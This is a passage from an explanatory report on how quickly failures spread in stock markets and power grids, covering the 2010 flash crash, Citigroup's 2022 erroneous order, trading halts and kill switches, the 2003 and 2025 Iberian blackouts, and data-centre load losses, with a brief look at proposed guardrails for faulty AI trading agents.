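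They explain this with a model in which traders choose among a limited number of strategies. Programs that act within milliseconds can use little past information, so they have few strategies, and many of them make the same trade at once. Typical price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders when strategies are scarce, but only roughly with the square root of that number when strategies are plentiful. Quadrupling the number of traders therefore quadruples the swings in the first case and roughly doubles them in the second.

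The data did not show who was trading, so Johnson and colleagues inferred the role of machines from timing and acknowledged that other explanations might fit. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) have since offered one in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*. They applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, during a "short squeeze", in which rising prices force traders who had bet on a fall to buy.

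Most events came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when standing orders are sparse. A single jump in the quoted price often accounted for most of the move, and the larger jumps tended to follow only a small amount of trading. The most likely cause, according to the study, is gaps in the list of standing orders. An order from a person or a program can set off a jump across such a gap. If this explanation is right, the events are still too fast for people to stop, but they need not come from programs reacting to one another.

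Prices also recovered less reliably than the sharp rebounds in Johnson and colleagues' examples suggest. Henrichs and colleagues found that a few prices recovered after a single trade, while many stayed near the extreme. Within 50 to 100 trades it was usually clear whether a stock would recover almost fully or only in part.

A count of uncorrectable events can overstate the danger, since even a 0.8 percent move in a single stock counts. The harm depends on what else responds to the bad price. An investor who sees it a minute later may lose nothing, but a program that sells automatically below a set price may already have sold.

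### Citigroup's mistaken order, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the value into the box for the number of units, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the firm about £62 million in total. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account.

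At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. The trader overrode 646 of them. The other 65 came from limits that traders could not override, which stopped $248 billion of the order. The London desk had no such limit on the total size of an order, although the firm's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final message that showed the remaining $196 billion.

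Further checks blocked another $7 billion. A trading algorithm began to sell the remaining $189 billion in small pieces over the rest of the day, which gave Citigroup time to intervene. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4 percent from its previous close. Automatic controls had suspended $163 billion of the order by 9:10, when the trader cancelled it. Citigroup had by then sold $1.4 billion, less than 1 percent of what the algorithm had received, and it lost $48 million.

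Citigroup's sales averaged $100 million a minute, not far below the rate at which Knight's unwanted positions grew. Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight, partly because its failure lasted less than a third as long. The error was also much easier to diagnose, because the trader who discovered it had made it and could cancel the order directly.

The people responsible for monitoring did not help. The team that normally watched the firm's own trades had handed monitoring over to another desk at 8:48 because of staff leave. That desk passed on none of the 284 alerts it received. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) records that a different team's system had filtered out 226 of the 234 notices of suspended orders. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four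 hours later.

### What could be reversed

Most of what the Los Angeles Times described as a trillion-dollar sell-off in the 2010 crash was a fall in quoted prices, which then recovered. By about 3 p.m. most securities were trading normally again. The main indices closed about 3 percent down on the day, slightly higher than they had been just before the plunge. Over 98 percent of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

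Exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Someone who had sold at half the earlier price did not meet that threshold, so the sale stood. The index recovered within half an hour, but that seller could not undo the loss once the trade went through. The length of the recovery window therefore depends on whose loss one counts.

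Knight's and Citigroup's losses were permanent. Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10 percent, so some people on the other side of its trades got better prices than they otherwise would have and some got worse. In July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with GETCO, another trading firm, and that October Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

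The prospect that exchanges would later cancel bad trades may have helped keep buyers away during the 2010 crash. A firm that buys a falling share often sells something related to limit its risk. If the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the sale leaves the firm with a position it never intended to hold. Firms told the regulators that they had weighed this danger when deciding whether to resume trading.

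## Trading halts and kill switches

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) ended the steepest part of the E-mini's 2010 fall by stopping trading in the contract for five seconds. A trading halt like this is a form of containment that a computer can start as soon as a price crosses a set limit, which gives people some time to respond.

### The five-second pause

CME had programmed its system to guard against one particular cascade. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order. If such orders were about to move the E-mini more than six index points, roughly half a percent, the system would stop matching buyers with sellers. It did so at 2:45:28 p.m. on 6 May.

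Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. The exchange then reopened with the same kind of auction it uses to open each trading day. The price had reached its low for the day in the second the pause began. It steadied when trading resumed and soon started to rise.

The auction matters as much as the delay. Suppose buyers are bidding for 10 contracts at 1,060, another 10 at 1,059 and 10 more at 1,058. An order to sell 30 contracts immediately takes the price down to 1,058, which may trigger more stop orders. If the exchange waits five seconds and new buyers bid for 30 contracts at 1,060, all 30 sell at 1,060 and the order does not trigger more stop orders by lowering the price.

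The pause would have achieved little without new buyers. If a loss keeps doubling after a five-second freeze, the freeze only extends a 100-second recovery window to 105 seconds. Enough buyers returned to stop the fall, but the market remained fragile. According to FIA's *Special Report* (2010), the gap between the best buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of standing orders stayed much lower than before.

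CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days after the pause, credited it with the recovery. The exchange had an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. Still, the timing makes the pause the most likely reason that the fall ended when it did.

In *The Five-Second Pause*, the sociologist MacKenzie quotes a market professional who said five seconds was "ample time" for traders to consider their positions, and notes that nobody in the online discussion disagreed. MacKenzie took the idea that so short a pause was ample as a sign of tight coupling in Perrow's sense. The decision was unusually simple, since traders only had to judge whether E-minis were cheap at about 5 percent below their price a few minutes earlier. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the SEC and CFTC thought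 the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

The pause covered only the E-mini, and some shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed its own trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, but brokers' systems sent orders to other exchanges that had not slowed. Less than two minutes later, Accenture's price there fell to one cent. A halt therefore has to cover every route an order can take.

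### Halts in US markets today

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that covered every exchange. The rule paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. "Limit up, limit down" (LULD) price bands have since replaced that rule. The LULD Operating Committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, administers them. The NYSE had already introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of 1987, according to Fortune (2020).

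| Control | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band, larger companies' shares above $3 | 5% from the average price over the past five minutes | Pause of five minutes if the price is stuck at the band for 15 seconds |
| Price band, other shares above $3 | 10% from the same average | The same |
| Market-wide halt, Level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes, only before 3:25 p.m. |
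| Market-wide halt, Level 2 | 13% fall | 15 minutes, only before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide halt, Level 3 | 20% fall | Trading ends for the day |

Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the 5 percent band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

If a large company's shares have averaged $25, nobody can trade them below $23.75, the lower band. When the lowest offer to sell drops to that price, the share enters a 15-second "limit state". Trading continues normally if buyers take all the offers at $23.75, or sellers withdraw them, within the 15 seconds. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a pause, which it can extend by another five minutes. A mistaken order that briefly lowers the price may therefore cause no pause.

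The bands respond more to the speed of a fall than to its size, because the average follows the price down. If a share fell 1 percent a minute for an hour and trades came evenly, the five-minute average would stay only about 2.5 percent above the current price, so the share would lose about 45 percent of its value without touching a 5 percent band. The market-wide halts respond to size, since they measure from the previous day's close, but only a fall in the index triggers them.

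Protection is weaker at night. US exchanges were due to start overnight trading on the evening of 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. the price bands are generally 20 percent wide, and reaching one does not trigger a pause. The SEC order that approved them, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), lets the exchange where a share is listed decide whether to halt it. If the exchange does, the share stays halted for the rest of the night, so that trading resumes when there are more buyers and sellers. The arrangement is temporary, and the exchanges are to propose a permanent one after studying overnight trading.

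### Stopping one firm

Halts stop everyone. A second group of controls acts on the firm that is causing the trouble, ideally before its orders reach an exchange.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset financial limit for a customer or the firm, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself. The rule does not mention a kill switch, but in the Knight Capital case the SEC treated clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system as one of the controls a broker needs. Several US exchanges have since offered their members a kill switch that cancels a firm's standing orders and blocks new ones.

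A limit on single orders does not stop a program that sends many small ones. CME already capped E-mini orders at 2,000 contracts in May 2010 to catch typing errors. The program that sold 75,000 contracts on the afternoon of May 6 split them into pieces far below the cap.

The European Union's rules are more explicit. Since January 2018, they have required firms that trade by algorithm to maintain a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Firms must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

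At its average rate, Knight would have built up about $12 million in unwanted positions in those five seconds, which it could have survived. But cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse trades already made, so a firm that used the function after 20 minutes would still own everything its program had bought.

A kill switch can also protect one firm while harming the market. In 2010, some firms stopped trading by using what MacKenzie describes as, in effect, a large red stop button on their traders' screens, and their withdrawal helped leave the market short of buyers.

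### What happened when halts were used

The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy pushed US shares down sharply at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds that day. The index did not fall far enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

Exchange-traded funds did worst. Each fund holds a basket of shares, and trading firms normally keep its price close to the basket's value by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With many shares paused or not yet open, these firms could not tell what a basket was worth or trade it to limit their risk, so they bid very low or stayed away. Vanguard's consumer staples fund fell 32 percent in the first minutes, while the shares it held fell about 9 percent. The pauses themselves caused trouble, because a pause in one security removed a price that traders in another depended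 on.

China's rule for market-wide trading halts was in force for four trading days. From January 2016, a 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall ended trading for the day. Both halts occurred on 4 January, the first day under the rule. On 7 January the index fell 5 percent within about a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 percent in roughly two minutes, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It denied that the halts were the main cause of the falls but acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which an approaching halt draws prices towards the level that triggers it.

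China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US thresholds. When trading resumed after China's first halt, investors knew they might have minutes to sell before the second halt stopped trading until the next day.

The US halts were tested in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On 9 March the S&P 500 fell 7 percent within six minutes of the opening and triggered the first market-wide halt since 1997, according to Texas Public Radio (2020). Three more halts followed, on 12, 16 and 18 March. The index closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 percent on the four days. On the first three, it closed below the level at which trading had stopped, but it never reached the 13 percent threshold.

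A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the March halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though its members were partly judging their own rule. The figures are at least consistent with a modest benefit. The market's continued fall does not mean that the halts failed, because investors had real news to absorb, and a halt gives them time to do so but is not evidence that the price is wrong.

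### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

If investors expect a halt, they have a reason to sell before it starts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this mathematically. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings while the market is closed, so they cut back as prices approach the threshold that triggers a halt. The possibility of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. It also narrows the range over which prices can move in a day, so whether investors are better off depends on why they trade.

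Evidence from real markets is less clear. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated strongly as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit. Panic selling should produce a stronger effect near the lower limit.

*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) examines the single-share pauses that US exchanges adopted after the flash crash by comparing paused shares with similar ones that were not paused. Traders behaved differently when a pause was coming. The pauses tended to break the run of rising or falling prices and helped the market find a new price, but they also left prices more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices wider than they would otherwise have been.

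The magnet effect is hard to measure more precisely because halts happen only on bad days. When prices fall faster near a threshold, the cause may be the threshold or just the news that pushed them there. The clearest apparent example is China in 2016, where the rule was unusually tight.

### Slowing trading by design

A halt acts after something has gone wrong, whereas some exchanges slow trading all the time. The US exchange IEX sends orders through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 0.35 milliseconds, so that it can update certain orders before a faster trader takes advantage of an old price. The delay is too short to help people intervene. MacKenzie puts the fastest human reaction, to a sudden sound, at about 140 milliseconds, 400 times as long as the delay.

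Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a larger change in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When the E-mini's price moves, offers to trade the matching S&P 500 fund are briefly out of date, and the first program to reach them makes a profit. The economists found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the total profit did not shrink. They estimated the profit at about $75 million a year for this one pair of products. The firms that posted the outdated offers bore the cost, so they offered to trade less, or at worse prices.

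Under the proposal, the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and match them in one auction at a single price. A program that is one millisecond faster than its rival would gain from its speed only if news arrived in the last millisecond before the auction, which happens 1 percent of the time. Firms would have to compete mainly on price and could keep larger standing offers, which are a buffer against sudden selling.

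CME's pause was in effect a single batch auction that lasted five seconds. Regular auctions would be much shorter. At ten a second, about 2,700 would fit into the steep part of the 2010 crash, which lasted about four and a half minutes, so the crash could still have ended before anyone understood it. The benefit would have to come from a larger volume of standing orders and from programs reacting to one another less often. Longer intervals are feasible. Taiwan's exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years, though it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. An exchange that slows down alone also risks losing business to faster ones.

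### Guardrails for faulty AI models

The Bank of England has raised the possibility of a halt aimed at AI. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in June, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents might respond to the same prompts or triggers in similar ways and so amplify a market fall. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents lead them to trade in herds.

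Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She did not specify a trigger or timetable in the speech. She also said that having a human approve every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

How well such a guardrail worked would depend on what set it off. If it stopped all trading after a large fall in prices, it would work whether or not AI was to blame. It would resemble the US market-wide halt, which has no counterpart in Britain, where exchanges suspend shares one at a time. If it stopped only the faulty models, somebody would first have to work out which models were faulty, which is the diagnosis a halt is supposed to avoid. In 2010 specialists needed months to establish who had done what. Regulators could skip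 the diagnosis by switching off every AI trader, but if those traders were making most of the offers to buy, the market would lose most of its buyers when they were most needed.

### What a kill switch needs

To work in time, a kill switch needs a trigger, someone or something with the authority to use it, and a stopped state that does less harm than the failure would. The trigger has to be a measurement that is available quickly and reliably shows trouble. The authority has to cover the whole system and be settled in advance, so that nobody loses recovery time asking for permission.

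Stock markets have all of these. Prices are public and update constantly. Rules set exactly when trading stops, and exchanges' systems carry them out. Shareholders still own their shares during a 15-minute halt. Exchanges also rehearse halts. According to NYSE's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism*, certain members of its exchanges must take part in an industry-wide test of the market-wide halt at least once a year.

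Even a market can be stopped safely only for a while. Hong Kong closed its stock exchange for four days during the crash of October 1987. Investors in futures still owed money on their losing bets, and many could not or would not pay. The government had to arrange a rescue of the fund that guaranteed the contracts. Share prices fell by a third on the day the exchange reopened.

Other systems usually lack at least one of the three. Power grids have clear triggers and automatic controls, but the controls cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, so using them causes a partial blackout. A freight network that relies on a learned component to route its trucks may lack all three. A bad route looks much like a good one until the goods are late, so there is no obvious number to watch. The shipper, the trucking company and the software supplier can each switch off only their own part.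 If they switch off the routing component, the trucks stay where they are until someone plans the routes another way, and any fresh food on board spoils.

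## Cascading blackouts in power grids

Relays protect a power grid by disconnecting equipment before it is damaged, usually within a fraction of a second. Each disconnection shifts load onto the remaining equipment, so relays that protect individual lines and power plants can help bring down the whole grid. This happened in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Neither blackout was an AI failure. Investigators traced the first mainly to overgrown trees, a stalled alarm program and poor preparation, and the second mainly to weak voltage control.

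### Why grids are tightly coupled

A grid has very little buffer between supply and demand. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that electricity travels at close to the speed of light and is expensive to store in large quantities, so power plants have to generate it as customers use it. Batteries have since added some storage, but supply still has to match demand continuously. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 60 cycles a second (50 in Europe). A large deviation can damage turbines.

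Operators also have little control over the route electricity takes. It divides among all available paths, and more flows along those that impede it least. Suppose three identical lines carry 300 megawatts (MW) each into a city. If one disconnects, the other two carry 450 MW each almost immediately, and if a second disconnects, the last carries 900 MW. A heavily loaded line heats up, stretches and sags. If it comes too close to a tree, current jumps to the ground and relays disconnect the line.

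Nobody can rearrange a grid during a cascade, so operators prepare in advance by trying to run it so that it can survive the loss of any single line or power plant. After such a loss, operators had 30 minutes under the North American standards of 2003 to make the grid safe against another.

Some connections between grids are looser. Québec exchanges power with its neighbours mainly over direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily than ordinary alternating-current lines. Most of the province kept its electricity during the 2003 blackout. But these links do not provide instant help when a power plant fails.

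### The slow phase of the 2003 blackout

The blackout of 14 August 2003 left about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without power. It lasted four days in some parts of the United States, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The blackout of August 14, 2003 started in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled, and nothing warned the operators that it had. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate data, but the operators relied on the alarms to show them which changes mattered.

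The computer that ran the alarm program failed at 2:41. A backup computer took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the operators. The staff restarted the main computer at 3:08, saw that its programs were running and believed they had solved the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, but they did not check with the operators.

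Three major lines failed over the next half hour or so. The first touched a tree at 3:05, while carrying only 44 percent of its emergency limit, and part of its load moved to the other lines. The second touched a tree at 3:32, at 88 percent of its limit. The third disconnected at 3:41, at 93 percent, after touching a tree for the third time that afternoon. The task force blamed the height of the trees, which FirstEnergy had failed to trim, rather than excessive sagging of the lines.

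People outside FirstEnergy noticed the trouble before its operators did. The neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called at 2:32 to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, and again at 3:19. The FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms, and so saw no problem. The lack of alarms misled the operator, just as an unlit indicator had convinced the crew at Three Mile Island that a valve was closed. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called repeatedly about voltage spikes and said at 3:46 that the plant might not stay connected much longer.

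The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to warn FirstEnergy. It had a program that used measurements to calculate the state of the grid, and another that tested what would happen if more equipment failed. The first program stopped working properly at 12:15 p.m. because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst corrected the error by about 1 p.m. but forgot to switch the program's automatic schedule back on, then went to lunch. By the time colleagues noticed, another line had failed and the program had not registered it. MISO had both programs fully working again at 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the fast cascade began.

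At 3:42 p.m., 88 minutes after the alarms had stopped, a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. Around 3:45, about 21 minutes before the uncontrolled cascade began, the shift supervisor told a manager that they appeared to be losing the system. Some operators still thought the main problem was on a neighbour's grid, and FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

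Repairing the alarms had also become risky. FirstEnergy and the software's supplier later concluded that only a complete restart would have fixed them. The computer staff discussed a restart with the operators after 3:42, but they decided against it because the operators would have had even less information during it.

The operators could still have tried load shedding, or disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest. The task force modelled cuts of 500 or 1,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41. The third line might have failed anyway because of the tree, but the cut would have kept the next major line, Sammis-Star, in service. Even 1,000 MW was only about 8 percent of FirstEnergy's load and less than 2 percent of the 61,800 MW eventually lost in the blackout.

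FirstEnergy was poorly equipped to make that cut. It could disconnect few customers remotely, and its plan for rotating outages involved calling out staff to operate switches. It also lacked an adequate automatic system around Cleveland and Akron for shedding load when voltage fell. Operators elsewhere might hesitate to shed load because they can be blamed for a small blackout when nobody can see the large one they prevented. The task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

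### The fast phase

The Sammis-Star line disconnected at 4:05:57 p.m., after a series of smaller lines had failed, and the cascade spread beyond northern Ohio. At 4:10:36, lines and power plants in Michigan began disconnecting in rapid succession. Nine seconds later, the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 4:12, the Northeast had broken into several electrical islands, areas no longer connected to one another.

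Control room operators had an hour to act after the first major line failure, but for most of that time they didn't know there was a problem. With working alarms and a practical way to shed load, FirstEnergy would have had a good chance of preventing the blackout. Once the Sammis-Star line failed, a team would have had less than five minutes to diagnose the problem and coordinate a response across several companies. The blackout is therefore weaker evidence that tight coupling makes correction impossible than those final minutes alone would suggest.

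### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds. It was the first blackout in Europe in which the cascade began with voltage that was too high, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel of 49 experts also included regulators.

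Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors supply it and raise the voltage (Bialek 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). A heavily loaded transmission line acts like a coil and a lightly loaded one acts like a capacitor, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

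#### A remedy with a side effect

Power and voltage in the grid began to swing at 12:03 p.m., half an hour before the collapse. These first swings lasted about five minutes, and investigators traced them to the controls of a renewable power plant. More swings came from 12:19 to 12:22. They followed a well-known pattern in which generators in Spain and Portugal speed up while those in eastern Europe slow down, and then the reverse.

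The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, followed a procedure it had agreed with its French counterpart. It reconnected ten transmission lines, reduced exports to France, and switched off some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. The swings died down, but the voltage rose because reconnecting lines and exporting less had left many lines more lightly loaded, and fewer reactors were absorbing reactive power.

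This is an example of interactive complexity. The operators chose an appropriate remedy for the problem they could see, but it moved the grid closer to a different problem. The danger was hard to recognise because the voltage was still within its permitted range.

#### The collapse

Wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated. When a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less reactive power and the lines around it carried less load. Both changes raised the voltage, which made more plants disconnect.

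| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces start to disconnect, removing 928 MW within about a second |
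| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Generators on a shared alternating-current grid have to turn in step. Those in Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe 22 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected.

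Many plants disconnected too early. Until 12:33:18, voltages on Spain's transmission grid stayed below 435 kilovolts, a level at which plants were still supposed to remain connected. Some owners had set their protection to act at a lower voltage, and some devices disconnected plants without waiting for a brief spike to pass. Bialek reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 928 MW group disconnected. Operators would have had only seconds to attempt a diagnosis that was still incomplete after an investigation of about ten months.

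Spain's rules also left almost no safety margin. They allowed the grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and let some plants disconnect above 435.

#### Why the controls did not stop it

ENTSO-E found that about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The remaining reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to switch them on manually and did not have time. According to pv magazine, operators also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

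Conventional power plants can adjust their reactive power continuously, but only ten were available to do so in Spain that day. Several of the large ones met the required level less than 75 percent of the time, and they faced no financial penalty for falling short. Wind and solar plants can also adjust reactive power through their electronic controls, and Portugal already used them this way. Spain's rules instead required these plants to keep a fixed ratio between reactive power and output.

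Automatic load shedding started at about 12:33:19 in both countries and worked as designed. Engineers had built it mainly for a shortage of generation, in which frequency falls and disconnecting customers restores the balance. Here, disconnecting customers raised the voltage further, because it reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. A fast, reliable automatic response can still be useless if its designers prepared for another kind of failure.

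The companies involved dispute who was responsible. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that power plants had a duty to provide. After the panel published its findings, the company said it "did not fail" (Enlit, *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, 2026). The panel did not assign liability. In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large power companies.

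Bialek argues that Spain added wind and solar plants faster than it adapted the way it ran the grid, and rejects some commentators' claim that renewable energy itself was to blame. Portugal had similar conditions but no voltage problem until Spain's collapse brought down Portugal's grid too. Low inertia, also widely blamed, does not explain the blackout either. Heavy spinning generators add inertia, which slows changes in frequency, but the panel's simulations indicated that more of them would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe.

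### Restarting a dead grid

Most power plants need electricity from outside to start, so restoring a grid is much slower than losing one. Engineers in Spain brought in power over the lines from France and Morocco. They also used hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, which is called a black start. Each of those plants supplied a small island of customers, which engineers enlarged and then joined to others.

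Eight such islands were running in Spain by 3:30 p.m., according to Power Peak Digest. Other attempts failed, including those in Galicia, Toledo and Andalusia, and engineers had to restore those areas from neighbouring ones. Portugal had its whole transmission grid back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain at about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after a collapse that took less than a minute and a half.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes several causes of delay in restoring power. Telephones failed at power plants and local distribution companies. Some plants designed for black starts were hard to start. Small islands, sections of the grid running separately from the rest, were difficult to keep stable because rooftop solar panels could reconnect and operators could not see or control them. A few megawatts of unexpected solar power can upset an island that serves only a few towns, though they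 hardly matter on a national grid.

Shutting down is therefore a poor way to contain a failure in a power grid. The separation from France protected the rest of Europe but left Spain and Portugal without power. A stock exchange can reopen 15 minutes after a halt with its records intact, while grid engineers have to rebuild the balance between supply and demand piece by piece. They also need practice, which is hard to get when large blackouts are rare.

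### When automation gives people more time

The ENTSO-E panel recommended that grid operators automate their shunt reactors. About half of those in France can already connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly, according to Bialek. In Spain, automatic reactors could have started absorbing reactive power while people were still working out what was happening. Even if the reactors had only slowed the rise in voltage, there would have been more time to recover.

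The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but it is uncertain whether reactors alone would have prevented the blackout. A reactor is either on or off, so it cannot follow a changing voltage smoothly. The panel therefore also wanted wind and solar plants to adjust their reactive power in response to voltage. Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to do so in October 2025.

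Other recommendations would leave more room for error or make failures easier to see:

- Spain should keep its main transmission grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, the normal European range.
- Grid operators should check that plants' protection settings do not disconnect them too early.
- Emergency plans should cover rapid rises in voltage as well as shortages of generation.
- Plants that provide black starts should undergo realistic tests every three years.
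- Grid operators and important power plants should have at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not depend on public networks.

The recommendations are voluntary.

Automation was also part of the problem in 2025. A plant's automatic controls caused the first swings, and automatic protection then disconnected the plants. Disconnecting a plant at high voltage protects its equipment but raises the grid's voltage further, whereas a reactor that connects automatically at high voltage lowers it. Automation gives people more time to respond if it counteracts the spread of a failure, and less if each device protects only its own equipment.

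### Machine learning in grid operation

Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, and people often have hours to catch a bad forecast. By contrast, the relays that disconnect lines within milliseconds generally follow fixed settings. Grid operators therefore tend to use machine learning where people have time to correct its errors.

That would change if a learned component directly controlled reactors or power plants. It might react faster than a person and prevent a collapse like Spain's, but the effects of a wrong action could also spread before anyone noticed. Incorrect input might also be harder to detect. In 2003, MISO's conventional program could not find a solution that fitted the incorrect line data, so staff knew something was wrong. A learned model usually produces an answer whether or not its input is correct, so its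 designers would need to add a separate check.

### Data centres that disconnect all at once

AI also affects grids through the electricity that data centres use, though data centres run many other computing services too. Their electrical protection, not decisions by AI systems, caused the disconnections described here.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The line's controls automatically tried to reconnect it several times, since many faults disappear by themselves. This one did not, so the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Relays correctly isolated every fault within 66 milliseconds.

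The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand when voltage dips caused data centres to switch to batteries and generators. Many data centres return to grid power moments after a dip. But some have a scheme that limits this, typically by keeping the building on backup power after three dips within a minute until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected then and stayed off for hours.

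Both schemes worked as their designers intended. Repeated attempts to reconnect a line are useful when a branch has brushed against it, and switching to backup power protects computers from an unreliable supply. Together, they turned one broken component into a sudden loss of demand that grid operators had not anticipated. The event resembles a small system accident in Perrow's terms, although it did no serious harm. Frequency rose only slightly, and voltage reached 7 percent above its nominal level before operators lowered it by switching off capacitors.

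A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a fault on another line in northern Virginia led data centres to drop about 3,000 MW of demand. Henry writes in *Large Load Risk* that existing controls returned the grid to its normal range, but more slowly than usual. PJM, the regional grid operator, reported no effect on reliability. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a Power Magazine commentary, Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia writes that the loss was about 3 percent of PJM's demand at the time.

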